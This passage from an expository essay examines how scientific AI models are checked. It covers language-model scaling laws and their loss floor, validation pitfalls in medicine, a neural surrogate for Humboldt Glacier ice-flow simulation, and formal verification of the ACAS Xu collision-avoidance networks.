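| Monte Carlo (random sampling) | 0.5 | × 4 | × 100 |
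| Language model, most favourable exponent | 0.1 | × 1,024 | × 10¹⁰ |
| Language model, computing power | 0.05 | × 1 million | × 10²⁰ |

Coveney and Succi took the exponents for language models from Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Scientists already consider Monte Carlo slow. A factor of 10²⁰ is beyond any conceivable computer, so Coveney and Succi conclude that brute force cannot make language models reliable enough for science.

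### Do fat tails explain the small exponents?

Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are so small. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a non-linear function. Without that function, bell-shaped (Gaussian) inputs would produce bell-shaped outputs, and the network could learn very little, but the function also distorts the bell curve. In complex systems, distributions that are not bell-shaped often have fat tails, so extreme values are much more common. About one in two million draws from a bell curve lies more than five standard deviations from the mean. In the Cauchy distribution, an extreme case, about one draw in eight lies more than five units from the centre. Estimates from fat-tailed data settle slowly, because a rare extreme value can shift them at any time. Coveney and Succi call this the resilience of uncertainty.

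The step from a distorted bell curve to fat tails is speculative. Coveney and Succi concede that the first does not imply the second. One of the functions they analyse limits every output to between −1 and 1, which rules out extreme values, and they write that the functions in common use seem to protect against long tails. For a Cauchy distribution cut off at 100 units, they calculate that the same accuracy takes 10,000 times as many samples as for a bell curve, but they omit a fourth root that appears in their own definition of the spread. Including it reduces the factor to about 10. A fixed factor of any size cannot explain a small exponent, because the error of an average still falls with the square root of the number of samples, an exponent of 0.5, as long as the variance is finite.

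Other explanations don't rely on fat tails. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word. Their formula has no adjustable numbers and closely matched the results for networks that they trained on two collections of text. Coveney and Succi have since adopted another explanation themselves. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) endorse a formula by Sharma and Kaplan in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data really vary. With d = 40 the exponent is 0.1, and with d = 100, their rough figure for language models, it is 0.04.

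### Loss is not the same as error

The training loss is the quantity that falls so slowly in these studies. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Coveney and Succi concede that this is only a training signal and that slight mispredictions of the next word often do not matter. They expect the distinction to disappear once models have to do quantitative science, but present no measurements to support this.

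A law for a model's loss cannot be read directly as a law for the number of mistakes it makes, because loss and error can change by very different amounts. For example, take a question with two possible answers. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 60% to 99%, its loss falls fiftyfold, from 0.51 to 0.01, but it chooses the right answer in both cases. If the probability rises from 49% to 51%, the loss falls by only about 6%, but the model's choice changes from wrong to right.

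The 2020 fits also assume that the loss can fall to zero, which it cannot, because text is partly unpredictable. Similarly, a model predicting a fair coin can do no better than give heads a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 per toss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* acknowledges that its trends must level off for this reason and expects its formulas to break down at scales several orders of magnitude beyond its data. Extrapolating them by a factor of 10²⁰ goes far outside the range in which anyone has tested them, a mistake that VVUQ is supposed to prevent.

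Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included the floor. After training more than 400 models, they fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. For Chinchilla, their model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Of this, 1.69 is the floor and only 0.25 is reducible. A tenfold cut in the total loss is impossible at any price, because it would take the loss far below the floor.

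The reducible part is the better measure of how much a model still has to learn. Cutting it tenfold requires 10^(1/0.34), or about 870, times as many weights and 10^(1/0.28), or about 3,700, times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by text, so it grows by a factor of about 3 million. That gives an exponent of about 0.15 for compute, which means that halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. The exponent is still much worse than Monte Carlo's, but 3 million is more than thirteen orders of magnitude below 10²⁰.

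The constants in this formula are also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, obtained significantly different values for the floor and for the exponent on data. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered data points from one of the published graphs. It confirmed that weights and text should grow in about equal proportion, but found that the uncertainty in the exponent for this balance was more than forty times what Hoffmann and colleagues reported. If both exponents in the formula were 0.34, which would produce equal growth, the factor of 3 million would drop to about 760,000.

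Succi and colleagues reply to critics who pointed to the floor, including Liu, Liu and Gore in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They argue that the floor makes matters worse, because the total loss flattens out as it nears the floor. With resources of N = 10⁶ in their units, the floor would have to be well below 1% of the starting loss for the total loss to follow an exponent of one third. Their mathematics is right, and even with 3 million times the compute, Chinchilla's loss would fall only from 1.94 to about 1.71. But the floor measures how unpredictable text is, which is aleatoric uncertainty, so it should not be counted as the model's error. Their argument about efficiency is stronger, because even the reducible loss falls slowly and each further improvement requires far more resources than the last.

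### What models have done since

In July 2025 Coveney and Succi wrote that raising language models to the standards of scientific inquiry was "intractable by any reasonable measure". By late 2026 such models were solving famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that a computer could check, and often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Developers achieved this without 10¹⁰ times the resources, so the claim was wrong as a forecast about mathematics.

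Much of the progress came from methods outside the scaling formula. Developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and gave them tools and programs that check their work. Coveney and Succi had limited their analysis to plain language models, and thought it highly unlikely that agents built from them would scale sustainably. But they saw promise in systems where a language model proposes ideas and other components test them. A proof checker is one such component. This approach suits mathematics and programming, where a program can reject wrong answers immediately. No such program can check a prediction that a patient will survive for five years, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about how well AI can predict a patient's prognosis.

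Progress at a given level of resources also depends on design. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter as many weights and trained on four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it scored more than 7 points higher on a broad exam-style test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that any "wall" is specific to a task, a resource and a range of budgets. It also conjectures that progress resembles a staircase, with structural changes allowing new rounds of improvement, but this still needs support from matched experiments.

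### Is passing the checks enough?

A well-known case from medicine suggests that a prediction can pass VVUQ and still be unfit to act on, contrary to the "if" in "if and only if". A neural network trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A validation study that compared predicted with actual deaths could therefore have found the network accurate. But a hospital that used it to decide which patients could go home would have put those with asthma in danger by removing the care that made the prediction true.

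Coveney and Highfield could answer that such a study validates the model for the wrong purpose. Engineers validate a model for a stated purpose, and predicting deaths under existing care is a different purpose from choosing who receives care. This is a good answer, but it makes the claim depend on how strictly one defines "pass". Passing comes close to guaranteeing that a prediction is fit to act on if the checks include a test of what happens when people act on it. It guarantees much less if the checks show only that predictions match observations within their error bars.

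A prediction could also pass every check and still have an error bar so wide that the doctor should order another test first, as with the patient whose risk lay between 5% and 25%.

### Is passing the checks necessary?

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, which stabilises mood, is still uncertain. Some medical ethicists cite such cases to argue that doctors should judge an AI system by its measured accuracy and not insist on an explanation. They add that trusting a wrong explanation has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a theory that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a doctor who chooses a less accurate model because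 it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

The argument is strong against requiring a known mechanism, but much weaker against requiring VVUQ. A randomised trial of lithium compares outcomes in treated and untreated patients, which is validation, and reports a range for the size of the effect, which is uncertainty quantification. Doctors' confidence in an unexplained drug comes from these two checks. Coveney and Highfield can therefore accept the example and keep "only if", provided they separate that condition from their other complaint, that AI gives no insight into mechanisms.

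Knowing how a treatment works still matters after a trial. The trial shows that the treatment worked for the patients who took part, but a doctor then has to judge whether it will work for someone older or with a second disease, and understanding the mechanism makes that judgement safer. The problem is greater for an AI system, because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while a network's inputs change with the scanners, the record-keeping and the patients. Without a theory of which changes matter, users need to repeat the validation more often. Critics can fairly count this extra work when they compare black boxes with simpler models.

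Verification is harder to defend as a requirement, because for most networks nobody wants the exact solution of the mathematical problem. Succi and colleagues note that developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, because training further can make the network worse on new data, and they regard this as a scientific weakness. But if hospitals thoroughly test the finished network under the conditions in which they will use it, how far its weights are from an ideal set makes no difference to patients. Programming mistakes do matter, and the same tests will reveal those that affect the results.

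Sometimes people can also check the answer instead of the model. Anyone who runs an AI-written proof through a reliable proof checker can use the theorem without knowing how often the AI makes mistakes. A chemist can use a network to choose which molecules to test, since the experiment will expose a bad suggestion, though some time and material will be wasted. Coveney and Highfield's claim holds in these cases if checking the answer counts as part of VVUQ, or if choosing an experiment is not a critical decision. Both readings are reasonable, but under them the requirement applies to the whole process that leads to a decision instead of to the AI system.

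That defence is weaker in emergencies. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast before a possible tsunami may be right to act on an unvalidated forecast, even though they lack the confidence that Coveney and Highfield's definition of "actionable" requires. So "only if" is a plausible condition for relying on a prediction, but too strict for acting on one. It is most convincing when the stakes are high, there is time to check, and no one can test the answer before acting on it, as when engineers predict whether a reactor's containment building will hold.

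## A neural network standing in for a glacier simulation

Humboldt Glacier in northern Greenland holds enough ice to raise the world's sea level by 19 centimetres. *The contribution of Humboldt Glacier, northern Greenland, to sea-level rise through 2100* (Hillebrand, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the glacier has retreated and sped up this century. Estimating how much ice it will lose by 2100 and how uncertain that estimate is takes many runs of a slow simulation. *A Hybrid Deep Neural Operator/Finite Element Method for Ice-Sheet Modeling* (He, Perego and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to speed this up by taking over the slowest part of the calculation.

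*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses this network as the running example for 16 recommendations on adapting the engineers' checks to machine learning. It recommends that modellers state what a model is for and under which conditions it should work, test both the program and the trained network, estimate the uncertainty of the predictions, and document their choices.

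### Replacing the slowest step

The simulation advances in short time steps. In each one it calculates how fast the ice is flowing at every point, and then uses those speeds to update the thickness of the ice:

change in thickness = snowfall − melting − net outflow

Calculating the speeds takes far more computation than updating the thickness. Ice becomes less stiff the faster it deforms, so the solver has to find the speeds and the stiffness together by repeated approximation. He and colleagues kept the thickness equation and replaced only the solver for the speeds. This combines physical theory with machine learning, an approach that Coveney and Highfield recommend and call "Big AI".

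The network takes two maps, one of the ice's thickness and one of the friction between the ice and the ground, and gives the ice's speed at any chosen point. It is a deep operator network, which has two parts. One learns a set of flow patterns that cover the whole glacier, and the other uses the maps to calculate a weight for each pattern. The speed at a point is the weighted sum of the patterns' values there.

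Nobody can measure the friction directly. He and colleagues started from an estimate fitted to the observed speed of the ice surface, generated random variations on it, and ran the conventional simulation for 100 years with each. They trained the network on yearly results from 280 of these runs and tested it on friction maps not used in training.

| Quantity | Difference between hybrid and conventional simulation |
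|---|---|
| Ice speed in the test runs | about 5% |
| Ice thickness, over 100 years | at most 3% |
| Change in the glacier's mass, over 100 years | up to about 10% |

He and colleagues give the error in speed as 0.4%. That matches their relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared speeds. Its square root, which is easier to compare with the other two rows, is about 6%, or just under 5% for the version they used in the hybrid.

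The change in mass is the quantity of interest, because it determines how much the sea rises. It is also the hardest of the three to get right, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If a glacier shrinks from 100 units of ice to 90, a 1% error in the final mass is a 9% error in the loss. Predicting the ice's speed more accurately doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the change in mass either. He and colleagues tried a training method that gives extra weight to the places where the network does worst. It cut the squared error in speed by 40%, but it seemed to make the hybrid slightly underestimate the loss of ice, and they had not yet found out why.

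The conventional simulation took 123 seconds per run and the hybrid took 24, so the hybrid was about five times as fast, or 11 times as fast counting only the time spent solving the equations. Generating the training data also took time. If each of the 280 training runs took 123 seconds, together they took nearly ten hours. Each hybrid run saves 99 seconds, so the hybrid makes up that time after about 350 runs, or somewhat more once the time for training is included. The network is therefore well worth having for an uncertainty study of 2,000 runs, the number in He and colleagues' demonstration.

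### What takes the place of the equations

The network imitates the output of the conventional solver without solving any equations itself, so verification has to measure how far it departs from that solver. This comparison cannot reveal the solver's own errors. If the solver's grid is so coarse that its speeds are 5% too low, a perfect network will also give speeds 5% too low, and a held-out test will show no error. Modellers therefore need to verify the solver, for example with the order-of-accuracy test, before comparing the network with it.

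Physics-informed networks are trained with a penalty for violating the governing equations. A modeller can put such a network's output into the equations at any point and measure how far it is from satisfying them, without running a conventional solver. But a small violation doesn't always mean a small error. For example, a network that places a falling ball one metre too high throughout its fall still satisfies the equation for its acceleration exactly.

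Problems with a known answer are still useful for testing the training program. For a slab of ice of uniform thickness sliding down a uniform slope, the simplest equations for ice flow reduce to

speed = (density × gravity × thickness × slope) / friction coefficient

A slab of ice 500 metres thick, on a slope of 0.005 and with a friction coefficient of 5,000 pascals per metre a year, moves at about 4.5 metres a year. A programmer can generate thousands of such slabs, train a network on them and check whether its predictions for new slabs match the formula.

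Jakeman and colleagues recommend another such test, similar to the method of manufactured solutions. The programmer fills a network with random weights, records its outputs for many inputs, and trains a new network of the same design on those records. The new network could match the original exactly, because it could have the same weights. If the error stays high despite plentiful data, something is wrong with the program or the training procedure. The programmer should compare outputs rather than weights, because equivalent networks can have different weights. Passing this test shows that the training works, but not that a network of this design can represent the flow of ice.

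### Why networks have no expected rate of convergence

The order-of-accuracy test relies on a rate of convergence known from theory, and most networks have no such rate. Mathematicians have proved that for almost any solver, a deep operator network exists that approximates it to any desired accuracy, but the proof does not establish how much data training requires or whether it will find the right weights.

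The error also levels off as the number of simulations grows, because more data reduces only the part of the error that comes from having too little data. The rest comes from the limited size of the network and from training that stops short of the best weights. Suppose that these two sources together contribute 2 percentage points of error, and that lack of data contributes 8 points with 100 simulations and half as much each time the number of simulations quadruples. The total falls from 10% to 6%, then 4%, then 3%, and never drops below 2%. A modeller who expected the error to fall at a constant rate would mistake this for a bug.

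The rates in He and colleagues' results are irregular. They trained networks on simulations of a standard artificial glacier, using two simplified versions of the equations for ice flow. The shallow-shelf version assumes ice moves at the same speed from top to bottom. The higher-order version, also used for the Humboldt results above, lets the speed vary with depth. The rates below come from the formula for the observed order of accuracy, with the number of training simulations in place of the grid step. A rate of 1 means doubling the number of simulations halves the squared error.

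| Equations, and distance over which friction varies | Squared error (× 10⁻⁵) with 180, 280 and 380 simulations | Rate from 180 to 280 | Rate from 280 to 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow-shelf, 80 km | 7.4, 4.8, 3.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Higher-order, 80 km | 7.3, 4.7, 4.1 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Higher-order, 40 km | 17.7, 14.7, 9.7 | 0.42 | 1.36 |
| Higher-order, 20 km | 30.4, 21.1, 19.7 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

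More data helped in every row, so He and colleagues reasonably conclude that the network converges well. But only the top row shows a steady rate of convergence, so nobody could use the others to detect a bug. Friction that varies over shorter distances is harder to learn because there are more possible maps of it.

Chance may explain some of the irregularity. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and both depend on a number called the random seed. A different seed gives a different network with a somewhat different error. The table gives a single figure for each error, so a reader can't tell whether the jump from 0.42 to 1.36 comes from the problem itself or from chance in one training run. Jakeman and colleagues therefore recommend that modellers repeat the training with several seeds and several samples of the data, and report the spread of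 the errors along with a curve of error against data size. This replaces a pass-or-fail test with a measurement of how much the result depends on chance in training. Repeating the training also takes several times as much computing, which reduces the advantage of a surrogate.

In *Leveraging interpolation models and error bounds for verifiable scientific machine learning*, Chang, Gillette and Maulik look for firmer guarantees in the older theory of interpolation, which provides rigorous error bounds, though these are often impractical to compute.

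### Training, tuning, validation and prediction

Even a network that matched the solver exactly would only reproduce the solver's predictions. Testing whether the glacier will behave that way requires comparing those predictions with real ice. Jakeman and colleagues ask modellers to state separately the conditions under which they verify, tune, validate and use a model. For Humboldt, this gives four steps.

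| Step | What modellers compare | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Training and verification | The network's speeds with the solver's | Simulations |
| Tuning | Simulated with observed ice speeds, to estimate friction | Measurements of the ice surface |
| Validation | Predicted with observed retreat of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float | Recent observations that played no part in the tuning |
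| Prediction | Nothing yet | None before 2100 |

A network can be trained on thousands of simulated glaciers, none of which resembles Humboldt, so success in training can't replace the later steps. Calibration can also easily use up the observations needed for validation. Hillebrand and colleagues, who simulated Humboldt without a network, fitted the friction to ice speeds from the winter of 2007–2008. They then used the retreat and speedup up to 2017–2018 to choose how friction responds to speed and how readily icebergs break off. This improved the model, but an independent test could then no longer use that decade and would need other data, such as observations since 2018.

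They had good reason to use the later data for tuning. In their model, friction depends on the speed of the ice raised to a power q, and speeds from a single winter can't determine q. Suppose the ice moves at 100 metres a year against a drag of 100 kilopascals. With a suitable coefficient, a law with q = 1 fits this perfectly, and so does a law with q = 1/5. Now suppose the front retreats and the bed has to supply 20% more drag. With q = 1 the ice speeds up by 20%, to 120 metres a year. With q = 1/5 it speeds up by a factor of 1.2⁵, to about 250. Hillebrand and colleagues needed values of q between 1/7 and 1/5 to reproduce the speedup near the front, where the ice's speed had tripled. Runs with these values predicted up to twice as much sea-level rise by 2100 as runs with q = 1.

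He and colleagues kept the friction coefficient fixed during each run, which makes drag proportional to speed, as with q = 1. This choice hardly matters for their aim of showing that a network can imitate a solver. But a hybrid trained this way could pass every comparison with its solver and still badly underestimate the ice loss.

### Why no data can validate the prediction for 2100

The prediction for 2100 is an extrapolation in two respects, and modellers can check only one of them today, which is whether the network can handle ice unlike the ice in its training data. He and colleagues tested this by running both models for 150 years, 50 years beyond the training period, and found that the difference in thickness kept growing, though mostly linearly. They also trained the network under a scenario of low greenhouse-gas emissions. Stronger warming would thin the glacier further and produce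 shapes that were not in the training data, but a modeller can run the solver for that case too and check the network against it.

The solver's own extrapolation to 2100 can only be checked against the real glacier. About a decade of observations has to support a prediction for the next eight, during which the grounding line may retreat tens of kilometres over ground where nobody has been able to use fast-flowing ice to tune the friction. New processes may also appear. Many of Hillebrand and colleagues' runs grew a large floating ice shelf by mid-century. Removing the floating ice from 2055 onwards, as a crude stand-in for meltwater breaking it up, increased sea-level rise by 1 to 2 millimetres. Ten more years of good agreement with observations would make the model more credible, but wouldn't test how it handles an ice shelf that doesn't exist yet.

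For strong warming, Hillebrand and colleagues estimated that Humboldt would add 5.2 to 8.7 millimetres to sea level by 2100. An earlier study estimated about 3.5 millimetres. The new range depends on a limit of 3 kilometres a year on how fast icebergs can break off, which they imposed to prevent runaway behaviour in the model. Three further runs with a limit of 5 kilometres a year gave 11 to 12 millimetres, well above the range, which is an example of model-form error.

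Jakeman and colleagues regard this kind of error as hardest to estimate in purely learned models. Hillebrand and colleagues could identify the doubtful parts of their simulation, replace them one at a time and see how much the result changed. A modeller can do some of this with the hybrid, because its thickness equation is explicit and its solver can be rerun with another friction law to produce new training data. A network trained only on past observations of the glacier has no separate friction law or iceberg rule to replace. A modeller could compare networks of several designs, but their predictions might agree and still be wrong, because all the networks would have learned from the same few years of observations.

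### How fast is a network compared with a good solver?

Speed is the main reason to use a surrogate, and published claims about speed are often unreliable. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids and compared its speed with a standard solver. They found 82 such papers up to April 2023, and 76 of them claimed that machine learning did better. They checked whether each comparison was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard solver was efficient for the problem. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) failed at least one check, 14 passed both, and two were doubtful.

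Equal accuracy matters when comparing speeds because a standard solver can also run faster by being less accurate. With a second-order method in two dimensions, making the grid step four times as long raises the error 16-fold, for example from 0.1% to 1.6%. It also leaves a sixteenth as many grid points and, if the time step grows in proportion, a quarter as many time steps, so the solver runs 64 times as fast. A network with an error of 1.6% that runs 50 times as fast as the fine-grid solver is therefore slower than the same solver on the coarse grid.

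McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard solvers, which outperformed the networks in seven. One network went from 24 times faster than the standard solver to 10 times slower when they replaced the solver's simple method on 100 grid cells with a more accurate one on 13. Another network kept its advantage, but it shrank from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7.

They also found signs that researchers leave out negative results. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 reported only successes, 12 reported successes and failures, and none reported only failures. They had excluded physics-informed networks from the main survey because standard solvers are already known to be far faster when the equations and starting conditions are given. Of 60 papers on such networks, only seven mentioned how the networks' speed or use of computing resources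 compared with a standard solver's. Coveney and Highfield compare such networks with purely data-driven ones, but an engineer choosing a method also needs the comparison with a standard solver.

The survey left out ice flow, weather and climate, so its 79% figure can't be applied to them. Still, He and colleagues' speedup has the first weakness that McGreivy and Hakim describe. The speedup is relative to the full-accuracy solver that produced the hybrid's training data, although the hybrid's estimate of the change in mass can be off by 10%. Running that solver on a coarser grid might have given the same accuracy as the hybrid with less computation.

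Jakeman, Perego and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of multi-fidelity methods for quantifying uncertainty in projections*, have since tried coarser grids and simpler equations on Humboldt itself. Their method combines many runs of cheap models with a few runs of an expensive one:

mean = average of many cheap runs + average of (expensive − cheap) over a few matched pairs

Suppose the fast and slow models' results each have a standard deviation of 10 units, but the difference between them for the same friction map has a standard deviation of only 2. Estimating the slow model's mean with a standard error of 1 takes 100 runs if we use only that model. Four matched pairs of runs, combined with 1,000 separate runs of the fast model, give nearly the same precision. The fast model's errors can be large, as long as they are similar across friction maps.

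A pilot study, which used 13 models and more than 11,000 friction values tuned to observed ice speeds, predicted that this method would cut the computing time needed to estimate the uncertainty more than 40-fold, from years to about a month. That figure is not directly comparable with the hybrid's fivefold gain per run, but it shows how much computing a modeller can save without a neural network. The study adds that learned surrogates such as He and colleagues' could compete with the less compute-intensive models it used.

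He and colleagues suggest a similar use for their hybrid, as the faster model in such a combination. The matched pairs would then correct its average error, so a poor network would increase the computation needed for the estimate instead of biasing it. They would not correct a wrong friction law, because the slower model's runs would contain it too.

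## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, to advise whether to turn. Its developers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for the avionics of the time. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table in simulated encounters.

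Simulated encounters cannot rule out a dangerous mistake in an untested situation. Testing every combination of 100 values for each of five inputs would take 10 billion runs and still leave gaps between the values. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead used formal verification to try to prove that an early prototype of the networks behaves correctly for every input in a given range.

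The prototype consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 units in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. It scores five advisories, which are clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. All 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes.

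### A proof for a network with two units

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Consider a network with two such units,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

where x lies between −1 and 2. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The simplest method is to combine the intervals of the two units. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The first unit reaches 2 only when x = 2, where the second unit's output is 1, so y can't be 2.

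Splitting the range of x into cases gives the exact answer, because within each case both units follow a simple formula.

| Case | First unit | Second unit | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x, so at most 1 |
| x above 1 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

So y never exceeds 1. The same method can refute a false property. For the claim that y never exceeds 0.9, the middle case provides a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

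Verification is difficult because there are so many cases. Each unit can be on or off, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations are impossible, such as the second unit above being on while the first is off, but a tool still has to rule them out. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every network.

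### Fewer cases

Reluplex reduces the number of cases by delaying splits. It searches for a counterexample with the simplex method, an algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and at first lets units break the ReLU rule. In the example, to look for a y of at least 1.1, it might set the first unit's output to 1.1 while x is still 0. To repair the first unit, it raises x to 1.1, but then the second unit's output must rise to 0.1 and y falls back to 1. If Reluplex repairs the same unit five times, it splits that unit into an "on" case and an "off" case. Splitting the second unit is enough here. When it is off, x is at most 1, so y is too. When it is on, x is at least 1, so the first unit must also be on and y is exactly 1. In the real networks, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

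Most of today's leading tools use bound propagation, which replaces the intervals with straight lines that depend on x. In the example, the first unit's output never rises above the line ⅔(x + 1), and the second's never falls below ⅔(x − 1). Subtracting one from the other gives

y ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − ⅔(x − 1) = 4/3

which is much closer to the true maximum than 2. A tool could prove that y never exceeds 1.5 this way without splitting anything. To prove that y never exceeds 1 it still has to split, but the lines fit more tightly within each case, so it usually needs far fewer cases. In the worst case the number of cases still grows exponentially.

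### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on one network and some on dozens.

| Property | Result | Total time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
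| 3. Never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | Proved for 42 networks | 8 |
| 4. The same when the intruder is ahead and moving away more slowly | Proved for 42 networks | 3 |
| 5. "Strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved | 5 |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | Unfinished | – |
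| 8. With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advisory, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False | 11 |
| 9. "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | Proved | 28 |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" for a far-away intruder | Proved | 6 |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was false for 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

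Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning whether small changes to the inputs can change the advice. At one of five test points, no change of up to 0.025 in the network's inputs altered the advice, but Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that did. At another point, proving that the advice was stable for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

### What current tools can handle

Researchers compare tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The tools run on hardware of equal cost, and teams choose their settings before the final test problems are public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS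 Xu problems, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of them. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement over Reluplex.

The winner's results on five sets of problems show how much the difficulty varies.

| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
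| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network was easier than some of the smallest because the number of weights matters less than the number of units that could be either on or off. Some of the VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most units in the same state. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate products poorly. Success rates also depend on how the problems were selected, and the designers of the transformer set had removed those that were easy to prove. The winner's overall success rate of 94% in the main track therefore doesn't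 show how often a developer with a new network would succeed.

Most of the image problems concern robustness. For example, a tool proves that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 cannot alter the network's classification of a particular photograph. Nobody can write a formula that specifies which images contain a pedestrian, so researchers prove that the classification stays the same under small changes to chosen examples. These proofs don't cover photographs that differ more from the examples, such as one taken in fog.

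Verification tools can have bugs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set contains few or no false properties that could expose a faulty proof, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other sets. Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect answers, although its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

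### Proofs and rounding

A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer on an aircraft rounds. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000, and 1 if it subtracts first. A network that contains such a sum can give different outputs on two machines that add in a different order, and a proof about the exact value, 1, is wrong for one of them.

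Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verification tool they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Because the networks were designed to cause such errors, the result doesn't show that ordinary networks often violate proved properties, but it matters if a developer gets a network from an untrusted source. Even for an ordinary network, a developer should prove the property with some margin and estimate how large the rounding errors could be on the aircraft's own computer.

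Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex also rounds numbers. It regularly measures the accumulated error and recalculates if the error grows too large, which makes a wrong result less likely but still possible.

### Is it the right property?

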